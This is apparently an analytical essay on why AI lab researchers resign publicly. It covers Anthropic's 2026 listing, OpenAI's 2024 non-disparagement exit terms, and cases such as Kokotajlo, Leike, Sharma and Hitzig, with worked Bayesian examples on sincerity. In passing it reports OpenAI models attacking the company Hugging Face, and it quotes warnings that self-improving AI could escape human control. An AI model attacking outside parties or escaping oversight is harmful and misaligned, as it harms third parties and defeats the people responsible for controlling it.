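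Coxon did become famous. He had a Wikipedia article within a day, gave interviews to Time and Wired, and discussed AI with the political theorist Rob Reich at Stanford in November (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). But his fame, like the listing, should be judged by what he could have expected when he resigned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's first post had 169 million by 13 September. Going by the earlier cases, he could have hoped for a few million views and some interviews, which would be a poor exchange for a large grant.

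Coxon arranged some publicity in advance. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo, who reports these times, regards them as signs of an ordinary press embargo, the kind anyone leaving with a message would use. The size of the audience is not evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Both true and false warnings can spread this way.

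The account of the forfeiture depends entirely on Coxon, who told Mills how long he had worked at Anthropic, what the six-month rule was, and that he had no vested shares. There is some reason to believe him, because Anthropic has the records and thousands of his former colleagues know the vesting rules, so lying would have been risky. However, companies seldom discuss a former employee's pay in public.

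*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI's potential* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, raises a different doubt, about whether he would have done more good by staying and pressing his concerns internally. He could also have waited for the cliff and given the money to safety research. But a recent recruit to a pretraining team probably had little influence over company policy, and someone who thinks his work is reckless may not want to do two more months of it for any cause.

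### A worked update on Coxon's sincerity

Invented probabilities can show how much these doubts matter. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the dates thinks that half of the people who announce a safety resignation left out of concern about safety. The rest wanted money or attention, or left for another reason, such as exhaustion or a quarrel. The table gives the chance that each kind of person leaves in the weeks before an expected listing, and the chance that each leaves just before their first vesting cliff and so gives up all their shares.

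| What moved the person | Starting probability | Leaves just before the listing | Leaves just before the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about safety | 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Money | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Attention | 15% | 30% | 5% |
| Something else | 10% | 20% | 5% |

In this example, sincere people ignore both dates, so their figures are what chance alone would produce. People who want money tend to wait for both dates. Those who want attention like to speak before a listing but would rather keep their shares. Tired or quarrelsome employees can often stay another two months.

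The first fact is that Coxon left before the listing. The chance that an insincere person does this is

(25 × 10% + 15 × 30% + 10 × 20%) / 50 = 18%

The likelihood ratio is therefore 20/18, or about 1.1, and the probability that he is sincere rises from 50% to 53%. The timing changes the probability little because resigning before the listing deters people who want money but attracts people who want attention.

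The second fact is that he gave up his unvested shares. The numerators above show that, out of every 9 insincere people who leave before a listing, 2.5 want money, 4.5 want attention and 2 have another reason. The chance that one of them also leaves just before a cliff is

(2.5 × 1% + 4.5 × 5% + 2 × 5%) / 9 ≈ 3.9%

This gives a likelihood ratio of 12/3.9, or about 3.1. Starting from even odds, the two facts together give

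1 × 1.11 × 3.09 ≈ 3.4

or odds of about 3.4 to 1, which is a 77% probability of sincerity. The calculation assumes that the two dates are unrelated for each kind of person. That is reasonable here, because the cliff depended on when Coxon joined and the listing depended on the company and its regulator.

The probability that he was after money falls from 25% to less than 2%, but the probability that he was after attention hardly changes from 15%. On its own, the listing date slightly favours sincerity, but here it lowers the probability of sincerity from the 80% that the forfeiture alone would have given. This is because the forfeiture almost rules out money, which leaves attention as the main alternative, and attention-seekers prefer to leave before a listing.

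The result depends on the invented figures, so the next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Ignore the listing | 80% |
| 60% of attention-seekers leave just before a listing | 68% |
| 30% of people who want money leave just before a listing | 75% |
| Ignore the forfeiture | 53% |
| Attention-seekers don't care about the shares, so 12% leave just before a cliff | 64% |
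| Only 1% of insincere people of any kind leave just before a cliff | 93% |

Different assumptions about the listing give answers between 68% and 80%, while different assumptions about the forfeiture give answers between 53% and 93%. If the grant was too small for anyone to care about, all four kinds of people would be equally likely to leave before the cliff, and the forfeiture would not be evidence either way. Learning the size of Coxon's grant would therefore help an observer more than learning more about the listing. The answer also depends on the starting estimate. With the original figures, a starting estimate of 20% rises to 46%, and one of 80% rises to 93%.

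### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics thought that Coxon's warning would help Anthropic whatever he had done with his shares. Osterhout notes that some people called the thread a marketing ploy. Benthall (2026) remarked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the subject was back in the news just when AI companies had "imminent IPOs" and their products were taking off. Parts of the thread do resemble an advertisement, such as Coxon's claim that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight".

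He also anticipated the accusation, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces. The denial alone is weak evidence, since anyone carrying out a stunt would say the same, but he gave a reason for it. In the longer text that Chat GPT Is Eating the World quotes, he said that executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If they were using fear to sell a product, they would probably sound more frightened in public than in private.

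Coxon is only one witness to those conversations. Colleagues publicly supported his account, but those who held Anthropic stock would also gain if fear raised its price, so a determined sceptic can discount their support too.

The marketing theory explains Coxon's intentions poorly, although he may have increased interest in Anthropic without meaning to, and the company's own warnings may be calculated even if his was not. He had left the company and given up his shares, and he was telling the public that it was irresponsible and that a ban on improving its product might be necessary. That would be a strange way to promote a company that expected to sell shares in five weeks, especially when some politicians were already considering such restrictions. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development and that a British member of parliament proposed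 banning "out-of-control" model development.

Anthropic listed about five weeks after the earliest date reporters had given in September, at little more than half the highest valuation they had mentioned. The offering was still a record size, and the shares rose on the first day. Someone could blame Coxon for the later date and lower valuation or credit him with the successes, but the outcome can't settle whether his resignation had either effect, because nobody can observe how the listing would have gone if he had stayed.

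A sceptic may be tempted to hold both views, saying that Coxon was promoting Anthropic if the warning helped the listing and sabotaging it if the warning did harm. Let T be the hypothesis that he timed his resignation to affect the listing in one direction or the other. Suppose the sceptic considers help and harm equally likely under T, and also equally likely if Coxon had ignored the listing. Then, if the warning does harm,

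P(harm | T) / P(harm | not T) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

The ratio is also 1 if it helps. The sceptic can fit either result to the theory afterwards, so neither supports it. For the outcome to support the theory, the sceptic would have to predict a direction in advance and accept the opposite result as evidence against the theory.

Promotion and sabotage are easier to test separately. Someone trying to promote the company would probably keep his shares, praise its control over its product and avoid mentioning a ban. Coxon did none of these things, although he emphasised how powerful the technology was. A saboteur hoping to profit from OpenAI shares would spare OpenAI and accuse Anthropic of something specific, preferably with documents. Coxon criticised both companies and released no documents. He also volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which its lawyers could have used to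 reassure investors.

Coxon's career interests do not clearly favour harming the listing either. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of philanthropic money for AI safety, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two listings. For example, the funder Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI models' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If Coxon joins a group like this, public alarm may increase demand for his work, but a failed listing could leave less money to pay for it.

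## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Unlike Coxon, people who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 risked losing shares they had already earned. The company had no listing in prospect, so nobody could have timed a resignation to its first day of trading. It was then worth about $80 billion, and staff could sell shares only in the occasional tender offers it organised.

Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had about $4 billion in vested equity in November 2023. Most people had far less, but according to Vox, equity often made up most of what OpenAI staff expected to earn.

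### How the exit papers worked

Employees joining OpenAI signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they did not, they would lose their vested units, the profit-sharing interests that OpenAI granted in place of ordinary shares. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims against an employer, so new recruits had little reason to worry about it.

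The release that people received on leaving went much further. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed on 17 May that it included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Under a secrecy clause, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that collected former employees' accounts, quotes a further clause under which signers who broke these promises would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", which in principle could have been more than they owned.

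An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects what an employee learned at work. A non-disparagement clause can also cover opinions based on public information, so a former OpenAI researcher who called the company reckless after reading a newspaper report about it might have broken her promise.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign before their exit agreements expired, although the underlying rule allowed 60. One person asked for another week to get legal advice, and a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

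One former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Because the units had no public market, he would have owned something worth a great deal on paper with no practical way to sell it. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity while still keeping a former employee from the money. Its incorporation documents gave it complete discretion over who could sell and allowed it to cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

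### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. He had hoped that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its models improved. By his account, he told chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and Altman seemed to agree, but little changed.

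Kokotajlo understood from the exit papers and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested units after 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the units, and he told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. He estimated that the units made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and TIME put their value at about $2 million. If both figures describe the same holding, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $350,000.

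He had no announcement ready. In online comments soon afterwards, he wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, did not yet know what he would want to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". Someone seeking publicity would be unlikely to give up $2 million for the right to speak later on a subject he had not yet chosen. His refusal is therefore better evidence against attention-seeking than Coxon's forfeiture, which came with a prepared statement and an exclusive newspaper story.

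Kokotajlo kept his units. He confirmed this in May 2024, after OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's, though early reports had said he surrendered them. His refusal is not much weaker as a costly signal, because the signal depends on the loss he expected when he refused. Even if he had thought there was only a one in four chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss would have been $500,000, more than all his family's other wealth. He could have guessed that publicity would force the company to back down, but he had no well-known earlier refusal on which to base that guess.

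His sacrifice tells us much less about whether his warnings were correct. In June, Kokotajlo helped organise a public letter from current and former AI company staff, and told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that he made only one specific complaint in the Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that there was so little detail because the signatories still owed OpenAI confidentiality. Kokotajlo had refused to take on new obligations when he left, but he was still bound by those he had accepted on joining.

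### Jan Leike and the people who left quietly

Sutskever and Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", then explained on 17 May that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture of safety. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his complaint that the company had put "shiny products" first.

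The two men had led the same team and left within days of each other, so the date cannot explain why one criticised the company and the other praised it. They may have disagreed. But Sutskever's polite farewell is weak evidence of what he thought, because he had so much equity at stake and had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman six months earlier, though he then publicly regretted it.

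Leike's disagreement with OpenAI was partly about resources. In July 2023 the company had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Journalists reported in 2024 that the superalignment team had not received what it was promised. OpenAI later told a group of US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company. Records of who used the computing power would help to settle that dispute, whatever Leike's motives were.

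Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*. A sceptic might see his criticism of OpenAI as that of a researcher on his way to a competitor. The move also suggests that he objected to OpenAI's priorities rather than to building powerful AI at all, whereas Coxon doubted that any private company should build it. But Leike took some risk by speaking then, because OpenAI did not release its former staff from their promises until six days later.

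Other people gave no reason when they left. William Saunders, who had also worked on superalignment, resigned on 15 February 2024 and described some of his work in an online post without saying why he had quit. When someone asked, he replied "no comment". In March there was still no public sign of his concern, but on 4 June he signed the public letter that Kokotajlo had helped to organise. Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Few of them became known to the public as Kokotajlo and Leike did.

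### OpenAI's apology and the release of former staff

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

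Vox then published documents that made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter warning a departing employee that she had to sign the release to keep her units. Altman had signed the incorporation documents of April 2023, which contained the powers to cancel equity and block sales. His signature shows that he had the opportunity to know about them, but it doesn't prove that he was lying, because executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read carefully.

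Over the next few days, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and wrote to former staff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the message of 23 May released most of them from these clauses and promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It did not release people whose agreements also included a promise by OpenAI not to criticise them. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated such terms, so those still bound may have included some of the former staff with the most to disclose.

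The release left some doubt even among people who received it. Some messages released them from the non-disparagement clause, while others said only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One signer noted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. Another wanted to announce his release but realised he might still have to keep the agreement itself secret, so he stayed silent until he had asked the company for permission to mention it.

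The same post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported a release. OpenAI had probably released many more who did not report it. Some people did not want to join a controversy, and others had nothing critical to say and saw no need to announce their release.

### What had changed by 2026

OpenAI's promise not to cancel units left open who could sell them. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. When the senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude critics from tender offers, the company repeated in its reply that it would not cancel vested equity. Former employees were able to sell in the SoftBank tender offer later that year.

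Former staff can still depend on the company for a chance to sell their equity. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (July 2026) described a former OpenAI researcher who held $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued. If anything, calling the equity overvalued makes it harder for someone in his position to sell.

In December 2025, OpenAI decided to end its vesting cliff. Bloomberg reported that the company said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. If Coxon had resigned from OpenAI after four months under that policy, he would have left with some vested shares, so his departure would have been weaker evidence that he was sincere.

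Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some past severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He wrote that Anthropic was removing the terms from its standard agreements, that people who had signed them could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. There is no public evidence that Anthropic threatened vested equity as OpenAI did. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 added a commitment not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

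The law has changed less than company practice. The June 2024 letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Its 13 signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, set up anonymous channels for reporting it, and not punish people who disclosed confidential information after other routes had failed. The four signatories still working at OpenAI signed anonymously. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the last request would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He also argued that product staff would be reluctant to include them in meetings or sensitive discussions.

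California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and addresses part of the letter's complaint. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not have to show that the company broke another law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting these dangers.

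SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. A researcher on a pretraining team such as Coxon's would probably not qualify, and the act does not protect anyone's posts on X. An employee who reports through these channels may attract no public attention, so outsiders could not count her among the concerned employees.

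Federal securities rules give employees another way to raise concerns, which matters more as a listing approaches. Since 2011, they have prohibited anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken this rule. An employee who believes that a prospectus misleads investors about safety can report it to the SEC despite her confidentiality agreement, but the rule gives her no general right to publish what she knows.

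### The price of leaving and the price of speaking

An employee who leaves gives up the shares she would have earned by staying, and under OpenAI's old exit terms she could also lose the shares she had already earned if she spoke out. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in vested units and earns another $50,000 worth each month. She is deciding whether to leave now or in three months, and she believes there is a 60% chance that OpenAI will cancel her vested units if she refuses to sign the exit agreement.

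| Her choice | Further units earned | Expected loss of vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now and sign | $0 | $0 |
| Leave now and refuse | $0 | $1.2 million |
| Leave in three months and sign | $150,000 | $0 |
| Leave in three months and refuse | $150,000 | $1.29 million |

If she signs the exit agreement, leaving three months sooner costs her $150,000. Refusing to sign costs her at least eight times as much in expectation, whichever date she chooses. She could sign or refuse on either date, so an observer who knows only when she left can't tell whether she gave up the larger amount.

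The cases of Kokotajlo and Coxon separate the price of speaking from the price of leaving. Kokotajlo could have resigned on the same day, signed the exit agreement, and kept everything he had earned, so nearly all of his expected loss was the price of speaking. Coxon had no vested shares to lose, so his sacrifice came from leaving before his shares vested. Someone who knew only that each man had resigned, and when, could not have worked out either sacrifice.

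Employees do not always choose when they leave, either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team, has said that OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his vesting cliff, with close to $1 million in equity at stake. OpenAI accused him of leaking information, which he disputes. By his account, the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. If that is right, his refusal is good evidence of how much he valued being free to speak, though the date of his dismissal is no evidence of his motives.

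### What silence can hide

People who resign without publicly criticizing their company may have no concerns about safety, or they may have agreed not to voice them. To see how much difference an exit contract can make, suppose 1,000 people leave AI companies, 400 because of concern about safety and 600 for other reasons. The table compares what happens when they can speak freely with what happens when speaking puts their vested shares at risk.

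| | Speaking is free | Speaking puts shares at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned leavers who warn the public | 200 of 400 | 20 of 400 |
| Other leavers who warn the public | 30 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| Probability that a person who warns is sincere | 87% | 95% |
| Probability that a silent person left out of concern | 26% | 39% |

Before an observer learns whether a departing employee spoke out, the probability that the employee left out of concern is 40%. Silence lowers it to 26% if speaking carries no penalty, but only to 39% if speaking puts shares at risk, because almost everybody then stays silent. Because the secrecy clause hid the contract, observers could hardly avoid treating silence as much stronger evidence against concern than it was.

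In the example, the number of public warnings falls from 230 to 21 when warnings become expensive, although the same 400 people are concerned. If a company then dropped its exit terms, warnings could increase elevenfold without anybody becoming more worried. An increase in safety resignations between 2023 and 2026 may therefore partly reflect greater freedom to speak, even if it coincides with preparations for a listing.

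The people who speak out despite the cost are also not a random sample of staff. They are more likely to be sincere than people who speak out at no cost, but they may also be richer, have fewer shares to lose, trust their own judgement more, or be more willing to fight an employer. Their views about the danger may be more extreme than those of equally sincere colleagues who signed. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is good evidence of what he believed, but weak evidence of what the typical member of OpenAI's safety staff believed.

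A contract can delay a statement as well as prevent it. The public letter of 4 June appeared twelve days after OpenAI released most former employees from such restrictions. If the company had been about to list that month, commentators could easily have seen the letter as an attempt to disrupt the sale, even though the release was a simpler explanation for its timing. Judging the timing of a statement requires knowing when the speaker became free to make it, as well as when they resigned.

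### What signing shows about belief

A critic can fairly reply that the people who signed still made a choice. Someone who believes her employer may cause human extinction and accepts $2 million to keep quiet about it shows that, at the time, she valued the money more than the freedom to criticise. She could have refused, as Kokotajlo did. The objection is strongest against people who were already wealthy, understood the terms and had something important to say.

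Signing shows that a person valued the money more than the expected benefit of speaking. That benefit depends on how worried she is, what she could lawfully say, and whether anyone would act on it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may still expect one more critical post to achieve nothing, especially if confidentiality prevents her from giving evidence. She might also think she could do more good by giving the $2 million to safety research.

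One signer's account in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* does not suggest greed or indifference. This person had made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and later sold all of it to avoid a conflict of interest with the work of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They had assumed the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. They thought other things did more to discourage criticism: confidentiality duties, the informal ways AI companies can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and a wish to remain a neutral expert.

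This account is also some evidence that the contract does not explain all the silence. If this person is typical, many former employees would have said little even without a non-disparagement clause. Some researchers prefer research to campaigning, and some had no serious complaint about OpenAI. The clause made silence less informative, but it does not mean that every silent person was secretly alarmed.

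Signing an exit agreement is much better evidence about how far a person's later statements can be trusted. Some former OpenAI staff took senior jobs in AI policy and safety evaluation, where the public might rely on them to judge the company. If one of them has promised never to criticise OpenAI and cannot disclose the promise, her favourable or neutral remarks about the company deserve less weight, even if they are sincere. Any criticism she makes deserves more weight than usual, because she takes a risk by making it.

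## Resignations and statements timed for attention, February and November 2026

On Monday 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI. By Wednesday both had publicly explained why, so exit contracts like those OpenAI used in 2024 don't seem to have stopped them. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and published it the day before the company's shares began trading. A sceptic could accuse any of them of deliberate timing, and the Center openly tied its date to the listing.

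### Mrinank Sharma's letter

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its creation in early 2025. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users. On his last day, he posted on X a letter he had shared with colleagues, in which he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises".

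Sharma's criticism of Anthropic was general. He wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked its footnotes and closing poem, and noted that he had begun with a lot of praise for the company. The American Bazaar thought he was insinuating that Anthropic does not act on what it says about safety. He may have meant that, but nobody can check the claim without knowing which decisions he had in mind.

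Reporters supplied context that Sharma left out. Business Today (2026) linked his exit to Anthropic's pursuit of a $350 billion valuation. Frankie Elliott of the broadcaster LBC noted that Anthropic had released its model Opus 4.6 about a week earlier. Landymore mentioned a fall in software shares after Anthropic released new plugins for its Claude Cowork product. In the same month, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. As head of safeguards research, Sharma might well have known about this change beforehand, and it would fit his remark about values, but nothing he wrote identifies it as his reason for leaving.

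Sharma said he hoped to take a poetry degree and devote himself to "courageous speech". More than a million views could help someone who wants to write or speak for a living, but they would help less with a career in AI, where an employer might wonder what Sharma was objecting to.

### Sharma and the tender offer

Sharma resigned five days after Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning a tender offer. He had worked there for about 30 months, so under the reported terms he could have sold shares whether he stayed or left. Doubts about those terms would at most have been a reason to delay resigning until the sale closed.

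A more plausible link is that someone who expects to sell shares soon can afford to give up a salary and study poetry. The offer might then explain why Sharma could leave in February, but not why he wanted to, and he could have been entirely sincere.

To establish even that much, an observer would need to know how many vested shares he held, whether he sold any, and when he learned that former staff could take part in the offer. The most useful fact would be the date he told his manager he was leaving. The offer did not affect his timing if he gave notice before he knew about it, but it probably did if he had decided to leave in the autumn and stayed until the terms were settled.

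His vesting dates matter too. If his shares vested every three months from an August start, one batch would have vested in February, before or after the 9th depending on the day he joined. Anthropic could also compare how many eligible staff resigned around the tender offer with how many resign in an ordinary month. A large increase would show that the offer influenced departures in general, but not that it influenced his.

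### Zoë Hitzig and the advertisements in ChatGPT

Hitzig, an economist, had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reported that she resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements inside ChatGPT. Two days later the New York Times published her essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit".

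She was concerned about advertising based on what users had already told ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she mentioned medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and warned that a company selling advertisements based on such confessions could manipulate the people who had made them. She did not trust OpenAI to keep its own promises about this. She did not object to advertising itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports her view that models are expensive to run and that advertisements bring in revenue.

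Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted Hitzig's "real and imminent" subject with Sharma's unnamed crisis. Part of her complaint was a forecast, since OpenAI had only started its advertising tests and she was worried about where they would lead. People can check this forecast by comparing OpenAI's later use of conversations for advertising with its original promises. If OpenAI keeps those promises for years, Hitzig will look mistaken, a risk that Sharma's letter does not expose him to.

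Newspaper essays take time to write and edit, so Hitzig almost certainly planned her exit before the Monday and chose the date deliberately. But the best day for publicity was also the day OpenAI began the advertising she objected to, so someone who wanted no attention might have resigned over it on the same date.

She gained standing, since an economist who studies technology companies can only benefit from a national newspaper essay on the subject she knows best. Edwards notes that she holds a junior fellowship at Harvard. Having a respectable position outside OpenAI makes her resignation weaker as a costly signal, but it also means she needed the publicity less than someone looking for work would have.

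### The statement of 18 November

The organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* introduced it with "In light of its public offering". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release from the Center for AI Safety, also linked the statement's publication to the listing. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They wrote that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and that it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter.

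The Center's statement appeared on the eve of trading, which suits a group that wants its criticism included in the next day's news reports. The date was a poor choice for lowering the share price or warning investors before they committed their money. Anthropic announced the final price that day, and underwriters normally collect orders before they set a price, so a warning to investors should have come a week or two sooner.

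The charges vary in how easily a reader can check them. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out three from the Center's announcement:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. The prospectus is public, so anyone can look. Nolan confirms the first half, quoting its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safeguards for more capable models, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. This is correct, though the statement's wording, that it did so "quietly", is harder to defend. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was criticising the change in the press at the time, and accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety".
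- Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Testing this requires the text of each bill and a record of what the company asked for, and people who agree on both may still disagree about whether a change weakened the bill or repaired it.

The conclusion that Anthropic is not a safe company is a judgement, and it could be true even if Anthropic is more careful than every competitor. That is close to the underlying disagreement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which careful developers succeed commercially and others have to compete with them. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, answered that argument on the day of the listing in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under the name So8res. He was not sure whether expecting to build a dangerous technology more safely than others makes it right to build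 it. But he argued that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic's leaders had not.

Some of the signatories could gain from damage to Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin runs River AI and co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. Both may compete with Anthropic for staff, customers or investment. But the list also includes the leaders of groups that want to pause AI and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it built as fast as possible, so no single policy would serve all the signatories. The phrase "self-serving regulation" may have helped them agree, because supporters and opponents of strict rules can each take it to mean the lobbying they dislike.

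Signing also takes very little effort, since a signatory just fills in a form and confirms an email address. The signatures are therefore evidence of how widely people share the criticism, but only weak evidence of how strongly any of them feels about it.

The Center benefits from publicity and influence, and perhaps from donations. But it could also lose potential donations, because much of the new money that people in AI safety were hoping for depended on Anthropic's listing, and wealthy employees may not want to give to an organisation that called their company reckless just before the sale.

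### The reputational argument

A public exit can change how people see someone who helped to build a dangerous product. She shares responsibility for whatever the company does until she resigns and becomes one of its critics. If a disaster follows, she can point to her warning, and if nothing happens, few people will remember it. A vague warning serves her best because nobody can prove it wrong. She may also need a new job, and a principled resignation greatly improves her chances with any employer whose business is safety. These benefits are greater just before a listing, when reporters are looking for critics.

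Landymore made this argument when Sharma left, writing that such resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or a new startup that promises to be safer, and that enough loaded hints will usually produce some headlines. He did not think the argument fitted Sharma very well, since poetry has little to do with the AI industry.

It fits others better, such as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who told Nolan in November that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". By then he had co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and will matter more if the public stops trusting what those companies say.

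The most successful example is Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan that its seven founders left OpenAI primarily because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, although some also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Their departure became the origin story of a company that uses its reputation for caution to attract staff and customers. Hours before trading began, Daniela Amodei, its president, told an audience at the Nasdaq exchange that a "safety-first" culture set Anthropic apart. The November signatories in effect made the reputational argument against a whole company.

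A person can benefit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. Anthropic's founders may have believed everything they said about OpenAI in 2021 and made fortunes from it later. People who are worried about AI safety also tend to look for work in the field, so both a sincere person and an opportunist would take a job there. A job that contradicts the warning is more revealing. A researcher who resigns because companies are moving too fast, then joins another company to help it move faster, should explain why.

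### Why someone speaks and why they speak now

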